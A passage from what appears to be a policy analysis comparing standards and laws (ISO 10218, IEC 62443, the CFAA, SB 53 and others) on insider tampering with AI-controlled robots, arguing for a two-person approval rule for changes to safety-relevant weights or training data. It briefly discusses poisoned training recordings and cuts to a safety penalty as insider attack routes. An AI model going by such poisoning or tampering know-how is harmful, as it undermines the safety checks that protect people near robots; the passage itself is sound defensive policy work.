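| ISO 10218 (2025) | Those who adopt it | Cyber threats that affect robot safety | Depends on the risk assessment | Documented assessment | Contracts and certifiers |
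| IEC 62443 | Those who adopt it | Attacks on industrial control systems | Yes; dual approval at the highest level | Audits and product tests | Contracts and certifiers |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Everyone | Intentional damage without authorisation | Yes | Proof of intent in court | Federal prosecutors; in force |
| Connected-vehicle rule | Car makers and importers | Software linked to China or Russia | No | Declaration of compliance | Commerce Department; from model year 2027 |
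| FCC robot ban | Suppliers of new foreign models | Products by origin | No | Exemption or authorisation | FCC; since 28 July 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier-AI developers | Theft or modification of unreleased weights | Yes | Published safety framework | State attorney general; since January 2026 |

A two-person rule would make several of these requirements easier to meet, and a company without one might struggle to convince an approval authority that it had dealt with insider attacks. But a manufacturer could also cite background checks, logs or restricted access. Training data are the weakest point, because poisoned recordings may enter the process long before there is a product to inspect.

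An owner's order is harder to regulate because the law usually treats the company as the responsible party, and the owner acts for the company. An engineer who cuts the penalty on the owner's instructions is authorised in the ordinary sense. If the cut makes robots unsafe, authorities can order a recall and injured people can sue. An executive who meant to hurt somebody could go to prison. These consequences come after the update, when the harm may already have happened.

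The Commission could narrow both gaps when it writes the AI requirements for machinery. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, which call for a procedure for handling modifications and clear responsibilities for managers and staff. Although the Digital Omnibus does not oblige it to, the Commission could require two people to approve any change to safety-relevant weights or training data, including one whom the chief executive cannot dismiss alone.
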